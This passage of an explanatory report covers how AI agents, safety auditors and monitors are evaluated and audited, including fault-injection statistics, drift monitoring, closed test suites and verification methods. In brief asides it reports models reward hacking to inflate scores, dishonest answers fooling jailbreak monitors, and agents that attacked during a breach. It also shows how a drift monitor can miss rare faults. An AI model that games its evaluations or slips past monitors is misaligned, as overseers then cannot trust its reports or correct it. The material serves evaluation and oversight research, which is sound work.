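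Repeating both kinds of run separates the effect of the fault from the agent's ordinary failures. Suppose the agent fails in six of 20 clean runs and ten of 20 faulted ones. The difference is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to +50, so the fault may still have no effect. If the rates stayed the same over 100 runs of each kind, the interval would narrow to between 7 and 33 points. The airline needs about 90 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 30% to 50%, but only about a dozen of each to detect a rise from 30% to 80%.

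Even then, the airline doesn't know which failures the fault caused. With 30 failures in 100 clean runs and 50 in 100 faulted ones, the fault accounts for 20 of the 50, assuming it never prevents a failure. The other 30 runs would have failed anyway. If the airline kept all 50 failures as test cases and labelled each with the planted fault, 60% of the labels would name a fault that didn't change the outcome. The share of wrong labels in Aegis and Who&When Pro may be far lower, since it depends on how often the unaltered tasks fail. Rerunning a sample of those tasks several times without a fault would give an estimate of that failure rate.

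An average over repeated runs can still mislead if a few runs dominate it. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, delayed one event in a run by a second and measured how much longer the whole run took. They used 30 programming tasks, with five runs of each task in each condition. In ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together, they found these increases in running time:

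| What they delayed by one second | Mean increase | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| A response from the model | 48.1 seconds | 13.9 seconds |
| A message between agents | 59.2 seconds | 6.6 seconds |

Seyedghorban and colleagues attribute these figures to a small delay cascading through many later steps. The gap between mean and median suggests that a minority of very long runs produced much of the increase. The ranking also depends on which measure is used, since the delayed message did more damage by the mean but less by the median. Some runs may have been long just because the agents happened to write more.

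The researchers could split the fault-free runs into two groups and calculate the "increase" from one to the other. The true increase would be zero, so the result would show how much difference arises by chance. Pakhomov and Nijkamp made a similar comparison before they fixed the seeds. Two live runs from the same state, with no restoring involved, differed for 13 of 24 states at the lower failure rate.

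### What the reference run leaves out

A golden run records what the system does without the planted fault, which isn't necessarily what it should do. Suppose the airline's agent always quotes last year's baggage fee. It will quote that fee in both the clean run and the faulted run, so comparing them won't reveal the error. A diagnostic that learns normal behaviour from such runs will treat the wrong fee as normal.

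Choosing only successful runs as references doesn't solve this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a study of 150 agent traces which reports that failures to verify results often appear in successful runs too. Aegis takes its list of errors to plant from MAST, the taxonomy that came out of that study, and its category of verification failures includes skipping a necessary check. An agent may therefore have skipped a check even in the "fault-free" run. An auditor that reports the skipped check would be right, but a test that treats that run as clean would count the report as a false alarm.

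A difference from the golden run also need not be harmful, so someone has to judge whether it matters. If the booking tool times out and the agent tries again, the trace has an extra step, but the passenger still gets the right flight. In SSCBench, the rule-learning diagnostic flagged nearly all the runs in which agents had coped with a planted fault.

### Certifying a reference

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a way to make the reference more trustworthy, intended for banks that use AI agents. Their *Golden Path* is an average over many runs. A language model turns the written reasoning from each run into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The Golden Path is the average of these vectors. It has to meet four criteria before a bank can use it:

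- *Coverage*: the prompts represent the agent's documented tasks, including unusual and hostile cases.
- *Consistency*: the vectors vary by less than a set limit.
- *Sample size*: there are at least 500 runs for the agents that pose the most risk, 200 for the middle tier and 50 for the lowest.
- *Human review*: people have marked the reasoning in at least 10% of the runs as acceptable.

In use, a monitor compares the Golden Path *g* with the average *p* of the agent's most recent runs, using the cosine of the angle between them:

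*D* = 1 − (*g* · *p*) / (|*g*| |*p*|)

*D* is zero when the two point in the same direction. If *D* exceeds a threshold, a person reviews a sample of recent runs, and if it exceeds 1.5 times that threshold, the bank takes the agent out of service.

To set the threshold, the bank needs to know how large *D* gets when nothing has changed. One method is to split the 500 reference runs in half and compare the halves. But in production the monitor averages only 100 runs, which is noisier than averaging 250. In the simulation, a threshold set this way flagged about 90% of high-risk agents that had not changed, when it should have flagged 5%. Narayanan and Nagaraj correct this by repeatedly drawing samples of 500 and 100 from the reference runs, so that the test matches the comparison the monitor will make.

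These criteria address several weaknesses of a single golden run, because the reference includes normal variation and people check at least part of it for acceptable reasoning. But the minimum review for a high-risk agent is only 50 of 500 runs. Even if reviewers chose those 50 at random and found nothing wrong, up to 6% of the reference runs could still contain unacceptable reasoning. For a low-risk agent, reviewers might check only five runs, and the same result would leave up to 45%.

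Averaging also makes rare faults hard to see. Suppose 98 of the last 100 runs match the Golden Path exactly and the reasoning in the other two is completely different, with vectors at right angles to the Golden Path's. *D* is only about 0.0002. If 20 runs had changed in the same way, it would be about 0.03. The monitor is therefore better suited to detecting a broad shift in how an agent reasons than an occasional false claim. Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so they treat drift as a reason for review and keep other tests alongside it.

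The proposal has been tested only in simulation, with artificial vectors in place of real reasoning. The monitor flagged every agent whose vectors had been shifted and none of the others. This confirms that the calculation works when the data fits the assumptions, but gives little indication of how often real agents would drift or set off false alarms.

The Golden Path expires when the underlying model changes. The bank must then suspend the agent, collect new runs and calculate a new threshold, because a reference from the old model may no longer describe normal behaviour. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose detecting such changes by regularly querying the provider's systems for the model's version. If the provider updates the model without changing the version it reports, the bank will keep comparing the agent with an outdated reference.

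## What can outsiders check when an evaluation framework is closed?

Suppose a vendor offers the airline a new auditor for its customer-service agent. The only result in the sales material is that the diagnostic "detects 97% of unsafe actions on our internal suite". The vendor doesn't release the suite, the software that ran it or the records of the runs, so the evaluation framework is closed.

The airline can still check whether the vendor's published figures and definitions are consistent. This kind of check sometimes finds errors, such as the mislabelled false-positive rate in the MI9 results. But this vendor has published only one percentage and no definitions, so the airline has very little to check.

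### The parts behind the 97%

| Part the vendor withholds | Check that becomes impossible | Question the airline can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Testing the same auditor on the same agents | Is the auditor on sale the one that scored 97%? |
| Test cases | Looking for shortcuts, duplicates and missing kinds of fault | Are the unsafe actions planted or real, and do any involve bookings? |
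| Harness | Rerunning the test | How many attempts did the auditor get at each case, and what could it see? |
| Tools | Confirming that actions had the effects the traces record | Did a working booking system respond, or a simulation? |
| Graders | Relabelling a sample by hand | Who decided which actions were unsafe, and what counted as detecting one? |
| Thresholds | Measuring false alarms at the same setting | How many safe actions did the auditor flag? |
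| Logs | Recounting the result and reading the misses | Which 3% did it miss? |
| Discarded runs | Recalculating the score with every run included | How many runs did the vendor leave out, and why? |

A detection rate is hard to interpret without the size of the test suite. An auditor that catches 32 of 33 unsafe actions and one that catches 970 of 1,000 both score 97%, but the lower 95% bound on sensitivity is about 86% for the small suite and 96% for the large one. Not knowing the threshold for flagging an action is a bigger problem, because an auditor that flags every action catches all the unsafe ones.

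Discarding runs can change the score without anyone falsifying a result. Suppose the suite has 1,000 unsafe actions and the auditor times out on 100 of them. If the vendor drops those 100 as technical failures and the auditor catches 873 of the other 900, its reported sensitivity is 97%. But an airline gets no warning when the auditor times out in live use, so the sensitivity that matters to the airline is 87%.

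The grader can also inflate the reported detection rate. Suppose the auditor catches 800 of 1,000 unsafe actions, and the grader, a similar model, overlooks 175 of the 200 that the auditor missed. The vendor then counts only 825 unsafe actions and reports a detection rate of 97%, when the true rate is 80%. Someone with the logs could discover this by labelling a sample of the actions counted as safe. Logs are probably the most useful part to release, because outsiders can also use them to recount the results and search for shortcuts. Outsiders can find discarded runs only if the vendor releases all the logs.

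### False, unverifiable, or verifiable by a few people

The airline could run its own test. If it plants 100 false claims and the auditor catches 60, the airline has a good reason not to buy the auditor. But the result wouldn't refute the vendor's claim, which covers only the internal suite, where the cases may be easier or of a different kind.

A company might claim that an auditor detected 97% of the unsafe actions in a closed test suite. The claim is *false* if the auditor did not detect that share. It is *unverifiable* if nobody outside the company can get the evidence needed to check it, though it may well be true. It is *verifiable by a few people* if, for example, a government institute can inspect the suite under a confidentiality agreement.

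When only a few people can verify a claim, everyone else has to rely on their competence and independence. The value of their check also depends on what the company let them see and whether they could publish an unfavourable answer. Readers can easily overestimate how much these people checked. METR's investigation at OpenAI, for example, did not cover whether the company's safeguards were effective.

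A vendor with an excellent auditor and a vendor with a poor one could both publish the same unverifiable claim, so the claim does little to help the airline tell them apart. Making such a claim isn't a sign of dishonesty.

### The evidential inversion

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that this problem is worst for the claims that matter most. In most of machine learning, they write, the norm of disclosure gets stronger as a result becomes more consequential. For safety claims about the most capable models, they think the relationship is often reversed, and they call this the *evidential inversion*. They rate five kinds of claim:

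| Kind of claim | Consequence | What outsiders can reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Standard machine-learning result, such as accuracy at classifying images | Low to moderate | Most of it, using published code, weights and a fixed test set |
| Score on a capability benchmark | Moderate | Some of it, since developers often release the prompts |
| Safety evaluation, such as the share of harmful requests refused | High | Little, because only a summary statistic is public |
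| Red-team summary, such as a finding of no significant help with weapons | Very high | Very little, because the summary comes without a protocol |
| Conclusion about systemic risk | Shapes government policy | Almost nothing, because there is no traceable method |

The first two kinds of claim are *descriptive*, meaning they are statements of what a model scored. The other three are *normative*, meaning they are judgments that a model is safe enough or that its safeguards are adequate. The vendor's 97% is descriptive. If the vendor added that the airline could therefore let its agent issue refunds unsupervised, that claim would be normative, and the vendor would need to give a reason why 97% is high enough. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that developers almost never publish the equivalent reasoning for red-team thresholds.

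These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, not counts from a sample of published claims. The five kinds also differ in ways other than their consequences. Image-classification tests use harmless pictures, while tests for help with weapons use dangerous material and often come from companies with products to sell. Those differences alone could explain the pattern. Either way, people who rely on the most consequential claims are the least able to rerun the tests behind them.

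Vishwarupe and colleagues also cite research on whether safety scores are valid. One study found that comparisons of attack success rates across systems often rest on measurements that aren't comparable. Another found that models can give dishonest answers that fool every output-based jailbreak monitor the researchers tested. These studies are good evidence that safety scores can be wrong, but they don't show that the more consequential scores are less reproducible. Rerunning an evaluation wouldn't necessarily expose such errors either, because someone would have to read the answers.

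### What the Transparency Index measured

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 indicators, giving one point for each indicator on which the company disclosed enough information. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

Most of the indicators have nothing to do with testing, so the average doesn't measure how closed evaluation frameworks are. The indicators on evaluation are more relevant. For an evaluation to count as reproducible, the company had to release the code and prompts.

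| What the company evaluated | Companies that disclosed results, out of 13 | Companies whose evaluation outsiders could reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 12 | 2 |
| Risks | 4 | 1 |
| Effectiveness of safeguards built into the model | 3 | 0 |

Far fewer companies disclosed results on risks and safeguards than on capabilities, which fits the evidential inversion. The last column is weaker support because each step down is a difference of only one company. Among companies that disclosed results, one in four had a reproducible risk evaluation, compared with one in six for capabilities. The Index therefore shows that hardly any company makes evaluations of any kind reproducible, but it doesn't show that reproducibility falls as the stakes rise.

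IBM was the only company with a reproducible risk evaluation. This shows that a commercial developer can publish one, but not that a company could safely publish a reproducible test of whether its model helps with biological weapons.

The fall in the average since 2024 is harder to interpret. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a drop of nine points in a weighted average of flagship developers, while Wan and colleagues compare 40.69 with an average of 58 the year before. Part of the fall comes from a harder test. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new in 2025 and only nine stayed the same, and Wan and colleagues made some of the others stricter. The set of companies also changed. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

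The scores also depend on how much effort a company makes. Companies could clarify or add to their disclosures after receiving their initial scores, and doing so raised the average score by 9.71 points. Companies earn points on the Index for disclosing information, regardless of how good their evaluations are.

### What was public about Claude Mythos Preview

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the gap with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released in April 2026. They chose it because they consider its disclosure arrangements the most cooperative currently observable. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, commits the company to publishing risk reports with as few redactions as possible. External reviewers are to receive private versions.

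Outsiders could read Anthropic's technical report, its updated risk assessment, and evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute. But Anthropic had redacted key sections of the risk assessment, and its capability evaluations relied substantially on internal methods. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that outsiders still could not reproduce the claims relevant to safety.

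The public can't verify what the redacted sections contain, but external reviewers may be able to if their private versions include those sections. A visible redaction is better than a silent omission because readers know that something is missing. AISI's evaluation is independent evidence about the model's cyber capabilities, but it can't provide the missing evidence on other risks, and it doesn't repeat Anthropic's own tests.

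Anthropic tried to make one evaluation easier to repeat by using a fixed index of about 100,000 web documents that people had checked, so that changes to the live web wouldn't affect the results. Outsiders can benefit from this only if they can search the same documents.

One release can't show how common such gaps are. If this is the most cooperative case, other developers presumably leave larger gaps. But "most cooperative" makes sense only among developers of models whose capabilities could be dangerous, since IBM scored well above Anthropic in the 2025 Index.

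### How errors came to light in open and closed tests

If closing an evaluation prevents outsiders from finding its errors, outsiders should have found errors in open evaluations. SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a good open evaluation to check. Each task gives a model the description of a problem that programmers had already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code from before the fix. The model's repair counts as correct if it passes the tests that failed before the original fix and doesn't break tests that already passed.

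Some of those tests rejected correct repairs, and some descriptions were too vague to determine what the tests required. In 2024, OpenAI therefore had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. It later had at least six engineers review each of 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had repeatedly failed to solve in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of these 138 tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended switching to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

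OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro with an automated process that used models' attempts and failures to flag suspect tasks. It estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. On the 731 public tasks, the pass rate of leading models had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of those tasks were broken, only 70% were sound, so models must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the set. They may have memorised or copied the solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

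FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI, is largely private. In June 2026, Epoch published a version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

| Test | Access | Who reported the errors | Extent of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | OpenAI, which had selected the 500 tasks | At least 59.4% of 138 audited tasks |
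| SWE-bench Pro, public set | Public | OpenAI, as a user of the test | About 30% of tasks, by estimate |
| FrontierMath | Mostly private | Epoch, which runs the test | 42% of problems |

The three percentages can't be ranked. OpenAI audited only the SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model kept failing, and those are the most likely to have tests that reject correct answers. The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500, and the true share could be higher because the audit left out the other 362. The percentages also cover different kinds of fault. A correction to a mathematics problem may be much less serious than a test that no correct program can pass.

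A closed test can be corrected, as Epoch did with FrontierMath, and making a test public doesn't guarantee that anyone will find its errors quickly. SWE-bench Verified had been public for 18 months before OpenAI published its audit, and three experts had approved every task.

Openness clearly changes who can look for errors and who can confirm them. Zhu and colleagues could run an agent that returns empty responses on τ-bench because the benchmark was public. OpenAI has an interest in finding SWE-bench tests that reject correct answers, because such tests lower its models' scores, but a sceptic can open a disputed task and judge whether OpenAI is right. Only people with access to the private FrontierMath problems can judge whether Epoch found all the errors and corrected them properly.

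Three tests aren't enough to establish whether openness leads to more errors being found, and nobody knows how many errors remain in any of them. The closed tests with known error figures are also a biased sample, because they exclude tests whose owners never looked for errors or found some and kept quiet.

### What secrecy protects

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that many details of safety testing are confidential for good reason. They don't think public disclosure alone can establish whether a developer's claims are accurate. But each reason for secrecy covers only some parts of a framework:

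| Reason for secrecy | What it can justify withholding | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage into training | Test cases, answers and any logs that quote them | Number of cases, model version, discarded runs |
| Misuse | Dangerous prompts, methods of drawing out dangerous abilities, logs of successful attacks | Sample sizes, uncertainty, the grader's error rate |
| User privacy | Real conversations and traces | Planted cases, the grader's instructions, totals |
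| Trade secrets | The diagnostic's design, internal tools, parts of the harness | Error rates, number of cases, discarded runs |

There are strong reasons to guard against leakage, as SWE-bench Verified illustrates. If the vendor published its suite, developers could train the next auditor on it, deliberately or not. But keeping the suite private doesn't stop the vendor from tuning its own auditor on the same cases. Outsiders would need to know how much the training data overlaps with the test, and Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed this. A company could publish the amount of overlap without revealing any test questions.

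The risk of misuse can justify more secrecy for a diagnostic than for an ordinary benchmark. An attacker who knows a monitor's exact instructions and threshold can try to stay just below the threshold. Publishing the monitor's sensitivity and false-positive rate at that threshold would reveal much less.

Privacy is the main obstacle to sharing tests built from live records, such as the ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI used to forecast misbehaviour, but it doesn't apply to tests that use invented passengers.

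Trade secrecy is the reason for withholding information with the least clear limits, because a company can claim it for almost anything. Companies also differ widely in what they treat as secret. IBM and Writer were the only companies in the Index to disclose what their models cost to build. Anthropic and Google have cited security as a reason for withholding other information, yet both described the measures that protect their models from theft.

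Companies also have other motives for withholding information. Wan and colleagues suggest that disclosing risks could expose a company to lawsuits from customers harmed by them, and that copyright cases discourage disclosure about training data. Withholding information for these reasons is understandable, but it protects the company rather than users or the integrity of the test.

In the airline's case, none of the four reasons would normally prevent the vendor from publishing the auditor's version, the number of unsafe actions in the suite, the false-positive rate, the number of discarded runs and how often the grader agreed with human labels. If the vendor reported these honestly, the airline would know much more about what the 97% meant, though it still couldn't rerun the test. Brundage and colleagues point out that readers can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened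 or withheld negative findings.

### Legal and contractual barriers

Outsiders who can't inspect a company's tests can sometimes run their own on its product. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside testers. Companies' terms of service often prohibited such testing. A researcher who tried to get past a model's safeguards to see whether it would help with an attack could lose their account or face legal action. Some companies had suspended researchers who reported flaws.

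Researchers who look for security holes in ordinary software have better protection. Many companies promise not to pursue those who act in good faith, and the US Department of Justice also has safeguards for such work. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for similar protection. Company terms may have changed since the Stanford brief appeared in February 2025.

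Five of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index disclosed that they give outside researchers credits to use their models. Credits make testing cheaper, but they don't provide legal protection or access to the company's own test cases, graders and logs.

Evaluators who get non-public access usually work under individually negotiated contracts. According to Brundage and colleagues, the public can rarely see the terms, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. If a company can block publication, an absence of critical reports could mean either that evaluators found no problems or that they couldn't publish the ones they found.

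The same could happen with the airline's auditor. Suppose the airline ran its test, in which the auditor caught 60 of 100 planted false claims, during a trial whose contract forbids publishing the results. The airline can decline to buy the product, but the next airline to consider it will see only the 97% figure.

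## How can claims about a closed framework be verified?

The vendor can support its 97% score without publishing the test suite. From least to most revealing, it can commit to the test in advance, prove which program produced the score, describe the test in a detailed report, publish the code that generates the cases, or let outsiders inspect everything in confidence.

### Committing to a test in advance

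A vendor can use a hash to commit to a test without showing it to anyone. Before running the test, the vendor puts the cases, the grader's instructions, the threshold and the rule for discarding runs in a file and publishes the file's hash. The airline sees only the hash, a short string of characters. If the vendor later shows the file to a reviewer, the reviewer can recompute the hash, and a match shows that nobody has edited the file since the vendor published the hash. The same method works for a forecast, such as how many false claims a new agent will make.

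A hash can reveal the contents of a short file. For example, a forecast given as a whole percentage has only 101 possible values, so anyone could hash all of them and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the file before hashing prevents this.

A vendor could also publish hashes of ten different forecasts and reveal only the one that came true. It should therefore number the hashes and reveal the forecast behind each one. A hash can't show whether the vendor ran the test before publishing the hash.

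### Proving which program ran

A matching hash also doesn't show that the vendor ran the committed test, or that the vendor ran it on the auditor being sold. Other technical methods address these two problems.

A *secure enclave* is a protected area of a processor. It runs a program on data that even the machine's owner can't read, then signs a statement containing the hashes of the program and the data. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows mathematically that a program produced a certain result from committed data, without revealing the data. A *reproducible build* turns the same source code into an identical program every time, so a reviewer who has read the source can build the program and check that its hash matches the one in the enclave's statement.

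| Method | What the airline sees | What it establishes | What still rests on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash published in advance | A string, and later perhaps the file | The file hasn't changed since that date | The vendor ran this test, and hadn't tried others first |
| Secure enclave | The score and a signed statement | This program produced this score from this data | The chip's maker and the security of the hardware |
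| Zero-knowledge proof | The score and a proof | The same, without relying on special hardware | The cryptography, and that the committed auditor is the one on sale |
| Reproducible build | Source code and a hash | The program came from this source | Reviewers understood the source correctly |
| Comparison of replies | Replies from the hosted auditor | They resemble the tested version's replies | The provider doesn't treat the comparison's prompts differently |

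In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) think enclaves and proofs could give evaluators deeper access to models without exposing sensitive information. But they expect these tools will first need to become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate. Enclaves, for example, still require all parties to be online at once.

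The computation a proof requires depends on what the vendor wants to prove. Proving that 970 of 1,000 committed verdicts match the committed labels takes little. Proving that a large language model produced those verdicts takes much more, because the proof must cover every calculation behind every reply.

The last row of the table matters to an airline that uses the auditor over the internet, because the provider could replace the model without notice. Suppose the tested version flags an ambiguous conversation 70% of the time and the hosted version flags it 50% of the time. Running each version 100 times would detect the difference more than 80% of the time. If the rate had only fallen to 68%, the airline would need about 8,400 runs of each version for a similar chance of detecting it.

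Brundage and colleagues include statistical checks of this kind in the second of their four levels of audit. A provider that recognised the test prompts could still defeat such checks by sending those prompts to the tested model and other users' prompts to a cheaper one.

All these methods can verify facts about files and computations, but they can't show that the test was valid. If the vendor's grader had overlooked most of the auditor's misses, an enclave or a proof would still confirm that the program had correctly calculated the 97% figure.

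### What a good report adds

To judge validity, the airline needs to know what the test contained. STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues that began with chemical and biological tests, sets out what developers should disclose about an evaluation. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) makes similar recommendations for tests of agents. It asks for:

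- the claim that the test is meant to support
- enough detail about the tasks to show which skills or failures they test
- the exact system, including its tools and safeguards
- the budget, such as time, tokens and number of attempts
- how the evaluators tried to draw out the behaviour
- how they checked for problems such as broken tasks, memorised answers and evaluation awareness

The token budget can change a result considerably. When the UK's AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens in a test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as performance under that budget, not as the most the model can do.

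Checking the successes by hand can matter even more. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes with a given reliability. A task's length is the time a person would take to do it. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some successes came from *reward hacking*, in which a model earns credit through an unintended shortcut. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours.

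A report that describes these choices lets the airline interpret the vendor's score and spot missing checks, but the airline still has to trust that the description is accurate. The playbook also doesn't settle how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, so it is least useful for diagnostics meant to detect deception.

### A public generator with a secret seed

Publishing the code that generates the test cases reveals more, and the vendor can still keep the cases themselves secret. Trashchenkov (2026), in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, does this for 41 families of electrical-engineering tasks. Each family has one public case and a generator that produces hidden ones:

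1. The generator takes the public case and redraws its numbers using a secret seed.
2. It keeps the new case only if a reference program can solve it, the evaluator accepts the solution, and no small change to the solution would score higher. Otherwise it draws again.
3. The agent submits an answer, and the evaluator recalculates the relevant quantities to score it.
4. The operator publishes only totals, because individual answers would give the hidden cases away.

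One family asks for the largest current in a short circuit. In simplified form, the answer is

*I* = 1.1 × *U* / (√3 × *Z*)

where *U* is the voltage and *Z* is the impedance, the circuit's opposition to the current. Suppose the public case has a voltage of 10.5 kilovolts and an impedance of 0.55 ohms, so the answer is 12.1 kiloamperes. If the secret seed changes the impedance to 0.44 ohms, the answer becomes 15.2. An agent that has memorised the public answer will fail, since the evaluator allows an error of only 0.1%.

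The generator produced 328 trial cases, eight per family, and the reference program solved them all. In 40 of the 41 families, all eight cases were different. In the other family, which asks the agent to locate a fault on a network, only four of the eight cases were distinct because there were so few possible locations.

Trashchenkov also tested three agents, with one hidden case per family:

| Agent | Mean score, public cases | Mean score, hidden cases |
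|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.973 | 0.995 |
| Cursor | 0.973 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode | 0.951 | 0.973 |

If the agents had memorised the public cases, they would probably have done worse on the hidden ones. The scores show no sign of this, though 41 hidden cases are too few to rule out a small effect.

Outsiders can inspect how the generator builds a case, but they have to trust the operator's choice of seed. A vendor running such a test on its own auditor could try many seeds and keep a favourable one. To prevent this, it could first publish hashes of the auditor and of a long secret number. The airline would then send a random number, and the hash of the two numbers together would become the seed. The vendor couldn't choose the cases, and it couldn't change the auditor unnoticed after learning them. Once the vendor reveals its secret number, the airline can regenerate every case, but the next round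 needs a new seed.

A sound procedure for drawing cases doesn't guarantee correct labels. In one hidden case of the fault-location task, all three agents named the same section of the network, and the evaluator marked them all wrong. Their answer fitted the fault indicator readings and the pattern of customer complaints, but the evaluator's model of the indicators had an off-by-one error. The benchmark's checks had missed the error because the reference program relied on the same function.

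Trashchenkov recommends checking a test for faults when every agent fails it. This works only while the agents are good enough that they seldom all fail for lack of skill. A better safeguard is to calculate some answers independently, as was done by hand for three families in the benchmark.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Some tests are too dangerous to describe in this much detail. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, should sort safety claims about the most capable models into three tiers:

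| Tier | When it applies | Who can check the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release creates no serious added risk | Anyone, using the prompts, code and scoring rules | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | Release would be risky, but confidential review is possible | A confidential panel or approved auditors | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | Even confidential review isn't feasible | Nobody outside | Background only |

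Researchers would have to list every safety claim in a paper and state its tier. They would also describe the system and setting they tested, along with any uncertainty. Reviewers could challenge the tier, so a company couldn't avoid scrutiny just by declaring its evidence too sensitive.

In the restricted tier, researchers must *right-scale* the claim, which means weakening it to fit what readers can check. If the airline's vendor followed this rule and allowed no review, it could mention the 97% as its own experience, but not as evidence that the airline's agent is safe enough to issue refunds unsupervised. The rule seems fair because the vendor doesn't have to release anything and nobody is accusing it of lying.

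Confidential review still depends on what the reviewers examine. Vishwarupe and colleagues include an invented submission with the claim that a model falls below a threshold for help with weapons, based on 2,400 secret prompts and a panel of model judges. By the submission's own account, nobody has estimated the judges' error rate or controlled for evaluation awareness. Reviewers could confirm every number in the submission and still not know whether the model is below the threshold.

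The proposal would start with the list of claims and add confidential review in the second year, for at most five papers per cycle. Even if NeurIPS adopted all of it, the rules would cover only papers submitted to the conference, so companies could still make the same claims in their own reports and sales material.

### Confirming a test or running another

An outside reviewer with confidential access can check the vendor's test or run a different one using their own methods. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls the first *confirmation* and the second a *robustness* assessment. Confirmation can involve rerunning the test, reviewing its design, or checking whether the results justify the conclusion.

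Confirming the 97% figure for the airline's auditor could mean rerunning the vendor's 1,000 unsafe actions and relabelling a sample. Relabelling could expose misses that the vendor's grader overlooked, which a rerun with the same grader wouldn't. A robustness assessment could use new false claims of kinds missing from the vendor's suite. It might show that the auditor misses half of them, but not whether the original 97% was correct.

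Confirming a result is often difficult. The Frontier Model Forum notes that reviewers may need a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, which are hard to obtain. Outputs also vary between runs. Reviewing only the test's design avoids these problems but can't catch errors in how the developer ran it.

OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent evaluation as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods. Such work can reveal problems that OpenAI missed, but it doesn't confirm OpenAI's own figures. In one case that Charnock and colleagues cite, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results, and METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

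### How much reviewers can see

Charnock and colleagues divide outside access into three levels. AL1, the lowest, gives reviewers *black-box* access, so they can send inputs and read outputs but not look inside the model. AL2 adds *grey-box* access to some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible tokens. AL3 gives *white-box* access to the model's internal calculations.

The levels also differ in what the developer tells reviewers. For a safety monitor, the least informative option is for the developer to list the safeguards in use. In the next, it also gives the monitor's error rates and thresholds, and in the most informative, it lets reviewers test the monitor directly. The airline would need at least the middle option to learn how many false alarms came with the 97%.

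Time also limits what outside evaluators can check. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week. In that time, reviewers can usually run existing tests, but they can't develop new ones or repeat those that fail.

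Brundage and colleagues classify whole audits by how much confidence they justify, using *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs):

| Level | Typical duration and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and a few internal documents | Obvious dangerous abilities, glaring gaps in documentation | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
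| AAL-2 | Months; grey-box access, sample logs and staff interviews | Careless practices, cherry-picked results | Undisclosed systems, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; white-box access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has anticipated | Several million dollars a year |

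The costs are loose estimates. In January 2026, the researchers considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be possible by mid-2026 and the two highest levels in 2027 at the earliest, if investment began soon.

AAL-2 is the lowest level at which auditors reproduce a sample of the company's own tests, so an AAL-1 audit of the vendor wouldn't necessarily confirm the 97%. A $1 million audit would be expensive for one airline, but 50 airlines sharing it would pay $20,000 each. The airlines would need to check that the audit still applied, because a finding about one version of the vendor's auditor may not hold for the next. Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically when the main assumptions behind them no longer hold.

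### What outside reviews have found

After six days with access to the agents' reasoning, METR disagreed with OpenAI about why the agents had attacked in the Hugging Face breach. The investigation shows that reviewers can contribute in a short time, but it provides little evidence of how well OpenAI's monitors perform.

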